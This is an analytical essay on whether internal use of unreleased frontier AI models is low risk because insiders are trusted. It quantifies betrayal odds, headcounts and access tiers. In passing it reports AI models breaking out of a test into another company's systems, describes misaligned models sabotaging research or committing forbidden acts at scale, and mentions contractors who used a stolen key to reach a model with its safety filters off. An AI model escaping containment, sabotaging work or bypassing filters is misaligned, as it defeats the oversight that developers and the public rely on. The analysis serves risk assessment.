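# The claim that internal use of frontier AI is low risk because insiders can be trusted

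## What the trusted-insider argument claims

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use new models internally before the public can use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The trusted-insider argument holds that this stage is low risk because the users are few, vetted, expert and accountable. People in the industry act on this view more often than they write it down.

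### Who uses an unreleased model, and for what

The users are insiders, meaning people with authorized access to a company's systems, premises or information, including contractors. They mostly use unreleased models to build more AI. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), staff used Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for research and development, model training, security and product safeguards, "in settings both with and without human operators". Without an operator, the model works as an AI agent, using tools to take many steps with little human input between them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also lists generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. An error or an act of sabotage in this work can therefore end up in the next model.

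Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that the period of internal use usually lasts weeks or months. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company never formally planned to make that version generally available. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a model called Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation and which it had no plans to release. Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that developers would keep some models internal. A model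 that can do the work of AI researchers saves a developer's scarcest labor, and the developer keeps that advantage by not releasing the model.

Staff also use a different product from the one customers get, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the differences. Developers often use helpful-only models internally, which are trained to comply with any request and lack the public model's refusals. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may read private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other tools, which customers cannot do.

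### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. The users of an internal model are few.
2. They are vetted: the company has checked them before and during employment, by anything from a call to a referee to a government security clearance.
3. They are expert.
4. They are accountable.
5. So misuse is unlikely.
6. So internal use is low risk.

A small group is less likely than a large one to contain someone with bad intentions, and a company can watch it more closely. Vetting should remove some of the people who would do harm. Experts know what a model gets wrong and which requests are dangerous, so they should make fewer mistakes. Accountability deters misuse because the employer knows who typed what and can dismiss, sue or report the person.

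The step from 5 to 6 needs two further assumptions, which people who rely on the argument tend to leave out. The first is that misuse by staff is the main way internal use could cause harm. If harm can occur without any user intending it, having trustworthy users addresses only part of the risk. The second is that insider misuse would not be so much more harmful that it cancels out its lower likelihood. Step 5 covers only likelihood, but risk also depends on how bad the harm would be. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee is a hundred times less likely than a member of the public to attempt something terrible, but that an unguarded and more capable model makes the attempt a hundred times more damaging. The expected harm per user is then the same.

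The best version of the argument, which Kwon and Casper describe without endorsing, is that a company can accept the risks of weaker safeguards in return for better performance because it controls the environment and "users are employees rather than anonymous actors". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Refusals, content filters and usage limits exist largely because a developer cannot tell which members of the public are malicious, but it knows who its internal users are. Safeguards can also obstruct research, because a researcher who wants to find out whether a model could help with a weapon learns little from a version that declines to answer. The argument can hold even if some employees are untrustworthy, as long as knowing, checking and supervising users reduces risk at least as much as removing the safeguards increases it. Whether it does is an empirical question.

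### Where people state it or assume it

No developer appears to have published the full argument. In February 2026, Anthropic made a formal case that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible", relying on tests of the models' goals, the limits of their abilities and monitoring. Its main claims did not include the good character of its employees.

Anthropic's treatment of some customers illustrates the reasoning. On its stronger models, it runs classifiers, automatic filters that block answers useful for making biological weapons. It lifts them for some users it has vetted: up to 10,000 exemptions for one large life sciences company, a few hundred other people, and any number of users with US Secret or Top Secret clearances working on accredited government networks. These users are customers, not staff, but the same principle applies, that people who have been vetted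 can be given access without the filter. Anthropic judged abuse of such an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible". Because millions of Americans hold a clearance, the argument for the government exemption can't rely on users being few and rests entirely on vetting and accountability.

Sometimes the assumption is unstated, and an assessment leaves out some insiders without arguing that they can be trusted. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic later acknowledged that its February assessment had not considered the platforms where about 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, rated and chatted with its models with the biological filters off. The episode counts against describing insiders as "few" and "vetted", but the company's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, which gives some support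 to step 5.

Some lawmakers have made a similar assumption, at least in part. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators introduced in September 2025, enforcement would begin only when a company releases a system externally. Kwon and Casper trace such gaps to product regulation, where officials expect the risk to come from customers' use. California's and New York's 2025 laws, however, do cover internal use.

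The argument came closest to being a policy proposal in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at both companies and among researchers over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and reserve them for internal use. Some people saw that as a solution. Anyone who prefers it on safety grounds must think a model is safer in the hands of staff than in everyone's. That is plausible, but the model could still be dangerous inside the company.

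### The statements against it

The main opposing text is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR criticized the many safety frameworks (developers' published policies on dangerous capabilities and safeguards) that concentrate testing just before release. That timing makes sense for cars and toys, which mostly endanger the buyer, but a powerful model can hurt people who never bought it. METR named three ways this could happen: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it "for ideological or practical reasons", and the model may pursue goals nobody gave it. METR therefore objected to "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe" and asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure models against theft and monitor their own staff's use.

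METR also objected to the first premise, arguing that a small number of users is itself a problem because society probably does not want a handful of people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Kwon and Casper make a similar objection to the fourth premise. Employees answer to the company, but the company does not answer to outsiders for internal use as it does when customers and journalists can see a product fail. Both objections concern power more than accident or crime, so a defender could accept them and still maintain that misuse is rare. METR's list shows that harm before release is possible, which is enough to refute "completely safe", but the trusted-insider argument claims only low risk, and the list does not estimate how often any of the three would happen.

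Three months later, Stix and colleagues attacked a different step, step 6. They wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" and focused on two dangers that do not require a bad employee: a company using a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, in its research, and a company gathering power unobserved. They expressly excluded most misuse, so their argument does not address step 5. They also acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies used their internal systems with minimal scrutiny. One of their recommendations was to tier access to internal models by need and possibly security clearance, which suggests they did not take for granted that insiders were "few" and "vetted".

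"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The remark is not an analysis, and a company under criticism has reasons to sound careful, but Anthropic depends heavily on internal models and had little to gain by conceding the point. The surrounding story was about models that staff found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, so the concern had little to do with whether the staff were honest.

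### Four routes to harm

These critics have different harms in mind, and a premise that guards against one of them may do nothing about another.

The trusted-insider argument best fits malicious insiders, who deliberately use authorized access to steal, to sabotage or to turn a model to a forbidden purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, gives two examples: an insider could copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hand them to a foreign government, or strip out a model's safety training and use it for a cyberattack. Maheshwari and colleagues list grievance, ideology and espionage among the motives, and note that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. Anthropic's February report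 excluded such insiders from its claim that its weights would be difficult to steal. Developers therefore rely heavily on trust to protect against malicious insiders, where they would use technical defenses against other threats.

A careless insider can cause harm without meaning to. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could direct an internal system toward a harmful goal through a badly written prompt. Vetting looks for dishonesty or divided loyalty and does little to detect haste. Of the argument's premises, insiders' expertise is the one that ought to help prevent such mistakes.

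The argument's premises may all be true of an employee and still not apply to an outsider who uses that employee's access. Somebody who steals a password or a software key gets every permission the company gave its rightful owner, and neither the owner's clean record nor the threat of dismissal restrains the thief. Anthropic noted that an attacker might exploit its exemptions for trusted customers by stealing a customer's key or by getting approved as a trusted customer. Somebody who takes a job under a false identity poses the same problem.

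Finally, the model itself can be a risk even when no insider is malicious or careless, because it may be misaligned and pursue something that neither the developer nor the user intended, or that they had forbidden. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memorandum by Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network about AI in government agencies, argues that a model with privileged access and the ability to act against its organization's wishes poses an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human one. Developers' policies took time to address this risk. Writing for Anthropic in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explained that the company's safety framework had so far come into force mainly against high-stakes misuse by humans, with commitments about the model's own conduct reserved for later models.

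The comparison with ordinary product testing also fails here. Transformer imagined General Motors letting employees drive souped-up trucks in a sealed arena, where any wreck stays inside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, instead gave the magazine the example of an airplane on a test flight that crashes into people who were never passengers. He had in mind a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. A defender can reply that expert and accountable staff would notice a misbehaving model and stop it. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on staff supervising the models, and it is weakest in the settings where Anthropic's models were already working without a human operator.

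## What "few and vetted" implies in numbers

A simple calculation can turn "few" and "vetted" into a yearly chance that someone betrays the company. The result depends heavily on headcount and on a per-person probability that nobody has measured.

### The chance of at least one betrayal

Call the number of people with access N. Call p the probability that any one of them betrays the company in a given year, meaning that the person deliberately uses that access to do harm. Each person stays loyal with probability 1 − p. If people decide independently of one another, all N stay loyal with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one betrayal in the year is therefore

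1 − (1 − p)^N

This example assumes p is 1 in 10,000, a value chosen because it is round and sounds reassuring. For 50 people, the formula gives about 0.5%, or roughly one bad year in 200. For 5,300 people, a plausible headcount for a whole frontier developer, it gives about 41%. Vetting that cuts p tenfold would lower the 41% to about 5%, but a tenfold growth in staff would bring it back to 41%.

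| People with access | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5,300 | 41% | 5% |
| 53,000 | 99.5% | 41% |

The 53,000 is not fanciful, since Anthropic's contractors with unfiltered access numbered about 50,000.

The risk grows with time as it does with headcount. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), Scott Sagan, who co-edited a book on insider threats, says they may be improbable on any given day but highly probable over time. For the well-vetted staff of 5,300, the 5% chance in one year becomes 41% over ten.

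The risk therefore depends on total person-years with access. A company that employs 1,000 people in one year, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the third accumulates 7,000 person-years. At a rate of 1 betrayal per 10,000 person-years, the chance of at least one betrayal is 50%, compared with 26% if the company had stayed at 1,000 people.

### Nobody knows p

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to model how long a conspiracy can stay secret. He tried to estimate p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's unsound forensic tests. For each, he counted the people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of a leak had by then reached at least one half. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million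 per person per year. For 5,300 people, the low estimate gives a 2% chance of a leak each year and the high one 73%.

Neither figure is a betrayal rate for AI staff. Grimes counted leaks, including accidental ones, and some of the leakers were exposing wrongdoing. He deliberately overcounted the people in on each secret, which lowers his estimates, and he could only use secrets that came out, which raises them. His equation also held only for groups of constant size, as his *Correction* (2016) acknowledged; for a growing group, one has to add up the risk over time, as in the staffing example above. The spread between the figures still shows how much the answer depends on the choice of p.

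A clean record is limited evidence that p is low. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 person-years without a betrayal. That takes nearly six years with 5,300 staff and 600 years with a team of 50. The company must also be confident that it would have noticed any betrayal.

The value of p also depends on what counts as betrayal. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a software key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which ran for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. A few people out of some 50,000 is roughly 1 in 10,000, though the two figures may not cover the same people or the same period. But these contractors took no model weights and did not access customer data. The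 p for breaking a rule is probably far higher than the p for attempting a catastrophe, and a defender of the claim can fairly use the smaller number when the harm in question is a catastrophe.

It helps to split p into parts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies report separately on an insider's motive, means and opportunity. To use invented figures, if 1 person in 1,000 has the motive, half of those have the skill, and one attempt in five gets past the company's controls, p is 1 in 10,000. Vetting lowers the share of people with a motive, and monitoring lowers the share of attempts that succeed. A more capable model raises the share of people with the skill, so p can rise from one model to the next even if the staff are just as honest.

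### Staff who influence one another

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but in a real company a merger, a scandal or a contract that staff find immoral can give many people a motive at once. Suppose that nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth p rises to 1 in 1,000. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that a staff of 5,300 produces at least one betrayer in a randomly chosen year falls from 41% to about 10%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the chance of a betrayal. In the bad year, however, a betrayal is nearly certain, and the company should expect about five betrayers, who may cover for one another.

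Outside recruiters break the assumption in a different way, because a foreign intelligence service picks targets and keeps asking. If it approaches 20 people and each has a 2% chance of agreeing (invented figures again), the chance that at least one agrees is 33%, whatever the average loyalty of the whole staff. Maheshwari and colleagues, who wrote the guide on risk reporting, consider foreign agents hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. A small team helps the defender by giving a recruiter fewer people to try, but it also leaves the recruiter fewer people to research.

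Even well-meaning staff add to the risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some consequential step alone. If everyone acts on personal judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group. An employee who releases a model's weights, believing the public deserves them, fits this description. Vetting for dishonesty would not identify this person, and each additional colleague with the same access adds another chance of such a misjudgment.

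Requiring two people for a dangerous action lowers the risk. Suppose the company assigns them in fixed pairs, and each person is disloyal with probability 1 in 10,000. Both members of a given pair are disloyal with probability 1 in 100 million, and across 2,650 pairs the yearly chance of such a pair is about 1 in 38,000, compared with 41% when one person can act alone. This improvement depends on the second person really checking. If the partner approves one request in ten without looking, a lone betrayer succeeds one time in ten and the yearly chance rises to about 5%.

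Nuclear security specialists have argued over whether more guards improve security. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that adding guards to nuclear plants might make them less secure. Bunn, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), accepted that more guards mean a greater chance of a traitor among them, and that hurried hiring can weaken background checks, so that p rises along with N. But he noted that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that one turncoat among five defenders matters far more than one among 20. He also showed how much the conclusion depends on the model. If each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, a force of six is worthless. If each extra guard instead multiplies it by 0.95, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn concluded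 that first principles could not decide between the models and recommended collecting data from mock attacks. AI companies face the same tradeoff, because having few insiders lowers the chance of a traitor, but a company also needs enough people to watch one another.

Finally, N depends on the type of access. Maheshwari and colleagues ask developers to count separately the people who can use an internal model, retrain it, copy its weights, or use a version with reduced safety filters. Suppose 5,300 people can chat with a model, 300 can retrain it and 20 can copy its weights. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betrayal per year, the yearly chances of at least one betrayer in each group are 41%, 3% and 0.2%. The claim that users are few may therefore apply to the 20 people who can copy the weights but not to everyone who can chat with the model.

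### Unlikely misuse can still be high risk

Security analysts usually calculate risk by multiplying probability by consequence. A Nautilus Institute paper on insider threats to nuclear weapons does this and finds a risk that few other human activities approach, even though people have long taken comfort in the belief that a nuclear disaster is improbable.

Multiplying probability by damage can show that the less likely event is the greater risk. Suppose, using invented dollar amounts, that each of the 50 people in the first example could cause a $100 billion catastrophe, while each of the 5,300 could leak documents worth $100 million. The leak is about 80 times as likely, at 41% a year against 0.5%, but its expected loss is $41 million a year, compared with $500 million for the catastrophe. Having few, vetted users keeps the probability of a catastrophe low but doesn't reduce the damage it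 would do, which a betrayer's expertise may increase.

Anthropic reasons the same way about sabotage by its models. In its report, the company calculates that if such sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe risk itself.

Maheshwari and colleagues reasonably argue that a developer must show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems and other tools already create, not that the risk is zero. If an employee could do the same damage with a model anyone can buy, access to the internal one adds no risk. This standard supports the claim that internal use is low risk when the internal model is barely ahead of the public ones, but much less so when the developer is holding a model back because it is unusually dangerous.

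### What remains when every insider is honest

The arithmetic so far covers only malicious insiders. The table below divides a total expected harm of 100 units a year among the four routes. The figures are invented, and the three columns represent different opinions about where the danger lies.

| Route to harm | Evenly spread | Mostly malicious insiders | Mostly the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insiders | 25 | 70 | 10 |
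| Careless insiders | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Compromised accounts | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Misaligned model | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Total with no malicious insiders | 75 | 30 | 90 |
| Total if few, expert users also halve carelessness and account theft | 50 | 20 | 75 |

Perfect vetting, which no company has, would remove a quarter of the harm in the first column and a tenth in the last. Even if a small, expert staff also made half as many mistakes and lost half as many passwords, three quarters of the harm in the last column would remain. The argument does well only in the middle column, where staff misuse is the main danger, as the argument assumes without stating it.

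Adding up the rows is a simplification because the routes overlap. For example, a careless instruction may set off a misaligned model, and a thief may use a stolen account to steer one. Some of the risk in the account-theft row would also exist without internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues judge that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one already on public sale, so their guide largely omits outside hackers.

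The row for the model is the one most likely to grow. Anthropic considers serious sabotage "very unlikely" where models can't reliably do complex technical work and people check what they produce, and "highly plausible" where models routinely do the work of senior staff with very little oversight. The post *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains why "few" isn't reassuring here. A company's engineers have broad access but are few, and its customers are many but have narrow access, while AI agents are likely to have broad access and to outnumber the people watching them. If an agent did something seriously forbidden in one task out of a million, and the company ran a million tasks a year, the chance of at least one such event would be 63%. The assumption of independence also fails badly here. A commenter on the post noted that a company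 can dismiss one bad developer out of 100, but 100 agents running on the same model share its faults.

### The defender's reply

A defender can accept all of this and still reply that both N and p can be made very small where it matters most. If strict vetting brings p down to 1 in 100,000 for the 20 people who can copy the weights, the yearly chance of a betrayal is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, even without a two-person rule. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends this kind of design for a developer's research secrets, dividing them into compartments and limiting who can see a complete one.

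The comparison with the public also favors the defender. Suppose 100 million people use a public model and 1 in 10,000 tries each year to do something terrible with it, which makes 10,000 attempts. A staff of 5,300 with p at 1 in 100,000 makes 0.053 attempts a year. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, an insider's attempt would have to do about 190,000 times as much harm as an attempt by a member of the public. Insiders also get fewer tries, since a company can fire an employee it catches testing its defenses or have them arrested.

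Much of that margin disappears once safeguards are included. If the public model's filters stop 99.9% of attempts, 10 succeed each year. If nothing stops the insiders, the break-even ratio then falls to about 190, which is a less comfortable margin when the insider has a stronger model with no refusals. Withholding a model from the public avoids adding public misuse but doesn't reduce the internal risk.

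Limiting access to a small team is also expensive and disruptive. RAND finds that the higher levels of protection require isolated facilities and substantial restrictions on ordinary research, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some secrets. A developer that wants all its engineers to write code with the newest model can't limit its use to 20 people. It can let only 20 people hold the weights, but their honesty doesn't affect what thousands of agents do with the access that everyone else has given them.

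## Staff numbers and access records

The calculations above use Anthropic's workforce of 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The company reported this number in the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before its initial public offering. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) also gives an earlier figure from the filing, about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Investors can sue over material errors in a registration statement, so these numbers are more reliable than most headcounts in the press.

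### How fast the companies are growing

Anthropic's staff grew about 5.6-fold in 21 months, from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if none of the original 940 had left, 82% of the September workforce would have joined after 2024. If growth was steady, the staff doubled every eight or nine months, so if nobody left, half of them had been there for less than nine months.

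The net increase averages just over 200 people a month, and the company also had to replace anyone who quit. Bunn warned that hurried hiring can weaken background checks on guards, and the same applies to any employer growing this fast. Anthropic told investors that someone might take a job there under a false identity to reach its data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list many risks in such filings, so this isn't evidence that anyone has done so. Fast growth also doesn't have to mean poor vetting. Anthropic had $112 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, so it can pay for more thorough checks than a startup could.

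Fast growth limits what a clean record could prove. Steady growth from 940 to 5,300 staff adds up to about 4,400 person-years. Even with a clean record, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that p was below about 1 in 1,500. At that rate, a staff of 5,300 would have a 97% chance of at least one betrayal each year. The true p may be far lower, but most of the staff haven't been there long enough for their record to show it.

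OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people and relayed by Fortune (2026). Most of the new hires were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI carried out the plan, at least 44% of its staff at the end of 2026 would have been there for less than ten months. But an organization chart in The Information, last updated on July 16, still gave roughly 4,500 employees (Palazzolo, 2026). Either hiring was well behind the plan or that number was out of date.

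The table applies the previous section's formula to these headcounts, as if every employee had the kind of access that matters.

| Company and date | Employees | Yearly chance of at least one betrayal if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 940 | 9% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | 41% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 4,500 | 36% |
| OpenAI, planned for end of 2026 | 8,000 | 55% |

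Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and xAI are all part of larger companies, so a corporate headcount that includes advertising staff or rocket engineers is of little use for judging them. The AI unit's headcount alone could understate how many people have access. If Google lets engineers outside DeepMind use an unreleased Gemini model, the model's users may greatly outnumber DeepMind's staff.

### What different employees can reach

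"Few" in the argument refers to users of unreleased models, and some employees, such as accountants, may never use one. Developers appear to have published almost no figures on how many people have each kind of access.

| Kind of access | What a malicious insider could do with it | Published number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Use an unreleased model | Get help from a stronger model than the public has | None |
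| Use a model with some safeguards off | Get answers that the public version would block | About 50,000 contractors at Anthropic; none for staff |
| Read the company's code | Learn its technical methods and pass them on | None |
| Change training code or retrain a model | Remove safety training or plant a flaw | None |
| Copy the weights | Run the model elsewhere, unsupervised | None |

The first row probably covers a large share of Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) describes an amended filing in which the company told investors that employees in research, engineering, sales and operations use Claude, its family of models, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. That seems unlikely unless nearly every engineer used it. But those figures don't separate unreleased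 models from released ones, and a salesperson may well be using the version that customers buy. Anthropic's descriptions of how staff used Opus 4.6 and Model 2 covered the kinds of work but not the number of users.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to give its staff wide access to its newest models. thezvi interprets its business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An executive who believes that has little reason to keep a new model from most of the engineers. A safety team may want to keep the user group small for the first few weeks, but each week of delay slows the company in its race to build the next model.

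Fewer people probably use versions without safeguards. Anthropic's 50,000 contractors worked with the biological filters off, but that is not the same as having a helpful-only model, because an ordinary model may still decline a request when its filters are off. The number of people at any developer who can use a helpful-only model is not public. A red-teamer, who attacks the model to find its flaws, has a good reason to use one, while a programmer who finds refusals annoying has a weaker reason. Without a count by role, outsiders cannot tell which kind of user is more common.

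In a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in one shared repository (a monorepo). They said anyone who could open it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, they said, where a determined person might still find crucial information.

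OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, and doesn't contain the weights or the critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI may guard its weights closely while leaving much of its engineering knowledge open to anyone who can read the code. It also didn't claim that all of its most sensitive work was in the restricted repositories. The sources were anonymous and some of what they described was in the past, but OpenAI did not deny in its reported reply that the monorepo had been widely readable.

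The reply is reassuring about theft of weights, although it gave no number. It is less reassuring about trade secrets, because someone can take a training method to a competitor without the weights. For that kind of harm, the relevant group at OpenAI was everyone with access to the code.

Access can also widen without new permissions. The monorepo was dense and complicated, which Reuters suggested may once have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An engineer who could technically open every file in 2022 might have needed months to find the important ones, but with an agent may now need an afternoon. The engineer's permissions would be the same in both cases, so a company that counts only permissions will underestimate how many people can make use of what they are allowed to see.

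Some employees can also alter the environment that is supposed to contain a model. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI staff often modified internal tools for their work, including sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models. They said the company did not always check these changes for security problems. An employee who loosens a sandbox's restrictions to get a test working can create a risk without having access to the weights. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. That should tighten the controls, but it also increases the number of people who can change them.

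Anthropic has described a more layered system. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*, the company set out a scheme in 2025 with "multiple clearance levels" for data and permissions for each role, which decide who can reach sensitive material. This is the right structure for a company that wants to claim that few people have dangerous access, but the description of the scheme did not include the number of people at each level, which could be 20 or 2,000.

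### People outside the headcount

Contractors are the largest known group of non-employees with access. Anthropic's roughly 50,000 contractors with access to models without the biological filters outnumber its 5,300 employees by more than nine to one. The comparison is rough, because the contractors may not all have been working at the same time. They also had much less access than an engineer who works on the code. The number of contractors meant to work with unreleased models isn't public, though a few got into Mythos Preview without authorization.

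Cloud providers add people from outside the developer's own staff. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and its contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, along with up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, according to the filing. To run a model on a rented machine, a developer has to load the weights into that machine's memory. Encryption and isolation built into the hardware can stop the provider's technicians from reading them, so working in a data center that hosts Claude isn't the same as having access to Claude's weights. But the people who administer and repair those machines work for another company, which does the vetting. The same is true on a smaller scale of the firms that host a developer's code and messages.

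Outside evaluators are few, but a developer may have to lift safeguards so that these non-employees can test for dangerous abilities. Their number is likely to grow. thezvi notes that Anthropic still intends to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. They add to the number of users but also improve oversight, and a defender of the claim could reasonably say that the improved oversight matters more.

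Early-access partners, the companies that get a model before the public does, fall between internal and external users. Each partner chooses which of its employees may use the model. If 50 partners each chose 20 people (invented figures), the model would have 1,000 more users, none of them hired by the developer. Partners are accountable to a degree because they have contracts and something to lose, but the developer can't dismiss a partner's employee and may not know that person's name.

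### Agents as users

These counts include only people, who may no longer be the main users. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents working at one time on its main internal platform in September 2026, or nearly six for every employee. If the platform were that busy around the clock for a year, the agents would work about 263 million hours, about as many as 126,000 full-time workers. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, and some agents spend time waiting for a test to finish. The share of agents that ran on unreleased models is not public either.

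At these volumes, even very rare misconduct adds up. If each task took an hour, the previous section's rate of one seriously forbidden act per million tasks would mean about 263 such acts a year at Anthropic, or five a week. At one per billion, the chance of at least one in a year would still be 23%. Both rates and the hour per task are made up, but they show how much misconduct the word "few" would have to include if it applied to agents too.

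The count is also likely to go out of date quickly. Rai reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, or about one doubling a month. The number of agents may not have grown as fast, because some of the rise may reflect a shift to more expensive models. Headcount grew only 5.6-fold over a much longer period, so nearly all of the increase came from greater use per employee.

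In April, the value of internal Claude use passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. EconoTimes reports that cash pay in the first half of 2026 was $510 million higher than a year earlier, so it must have averaged at least $85 million a month. Internal use was probably worth at least that much by April, and it kept growing.

A defender can object that agents aren't insiders in the sense the argument intends. They have no debts or foreign relatives, and a company can record their every command and restrict their permissions more tightly than an employee would tolerate. These are real advantages, but a company wants few users partly so that it can watch them closely, and agents make that harder. According to Anthropic's filing, the average volume of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level, so an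 engineer checking all of it would have that much more to read. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, which reduces the work for people but means that a model is checking the work of another copy of itself or a closely related model.

### What a company would have to disclose

A company that wanted to support the claim that its users are few could do it with a modest table, produced for each model while it is in internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues' proposal to count separately the people who can use, retrain or copy a model is the natural starting point. To be convincing, the figures would also need to include the following:

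- Everyone with access, whoever employs them. An employee count that leaves out 50,000 contractors is worse than no count, because it looks complete.
- The number of people who hold a permission and the number who used it in the past month. If 400 people can reach a helpful-only model and 30 of them do, the company could remove 370 permissions at little cost.
- The peak number at any one time and the total over the whole period. If a group has 20 places and half of them change hands in a year, 30 people have had access, and ten of them may now work somewhere else.
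- How long people had been at the company when they received each kind of access. At a developer where more than four in five employees arrived within 21 months, this would show whether new hires go straight to the most sensitive systems.
- The number of agents, the number of tasks they perform, and whether they act with their own limited permissions or borrow those of the person who started them.

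A developer could publish the number of staff in each access tier without naming anyone, and the figures would give a spy little help. A developer still worried about publishing them could show them to an outside evaluator, who could compare them with the access logs. The comparison matters because a company can wrongly believe that it has restricted access. Old permissions accumulate as people change teams, and temporary exceptions tend to outlast the projects that justified them.

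## Court cases, dismissals and leaks at AI companies

AI developers publish little about what their employees can access. But when an insider is taken to court, prosecutors or the employer have to describe what that person could access and what they did with it. The best-known theft cases at AI companies concern engineers at Google, OpenAI and xAI. A jury convicted the Google engineer, but the accounts of what the other two did come from their accusers.

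### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centers where it trains large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

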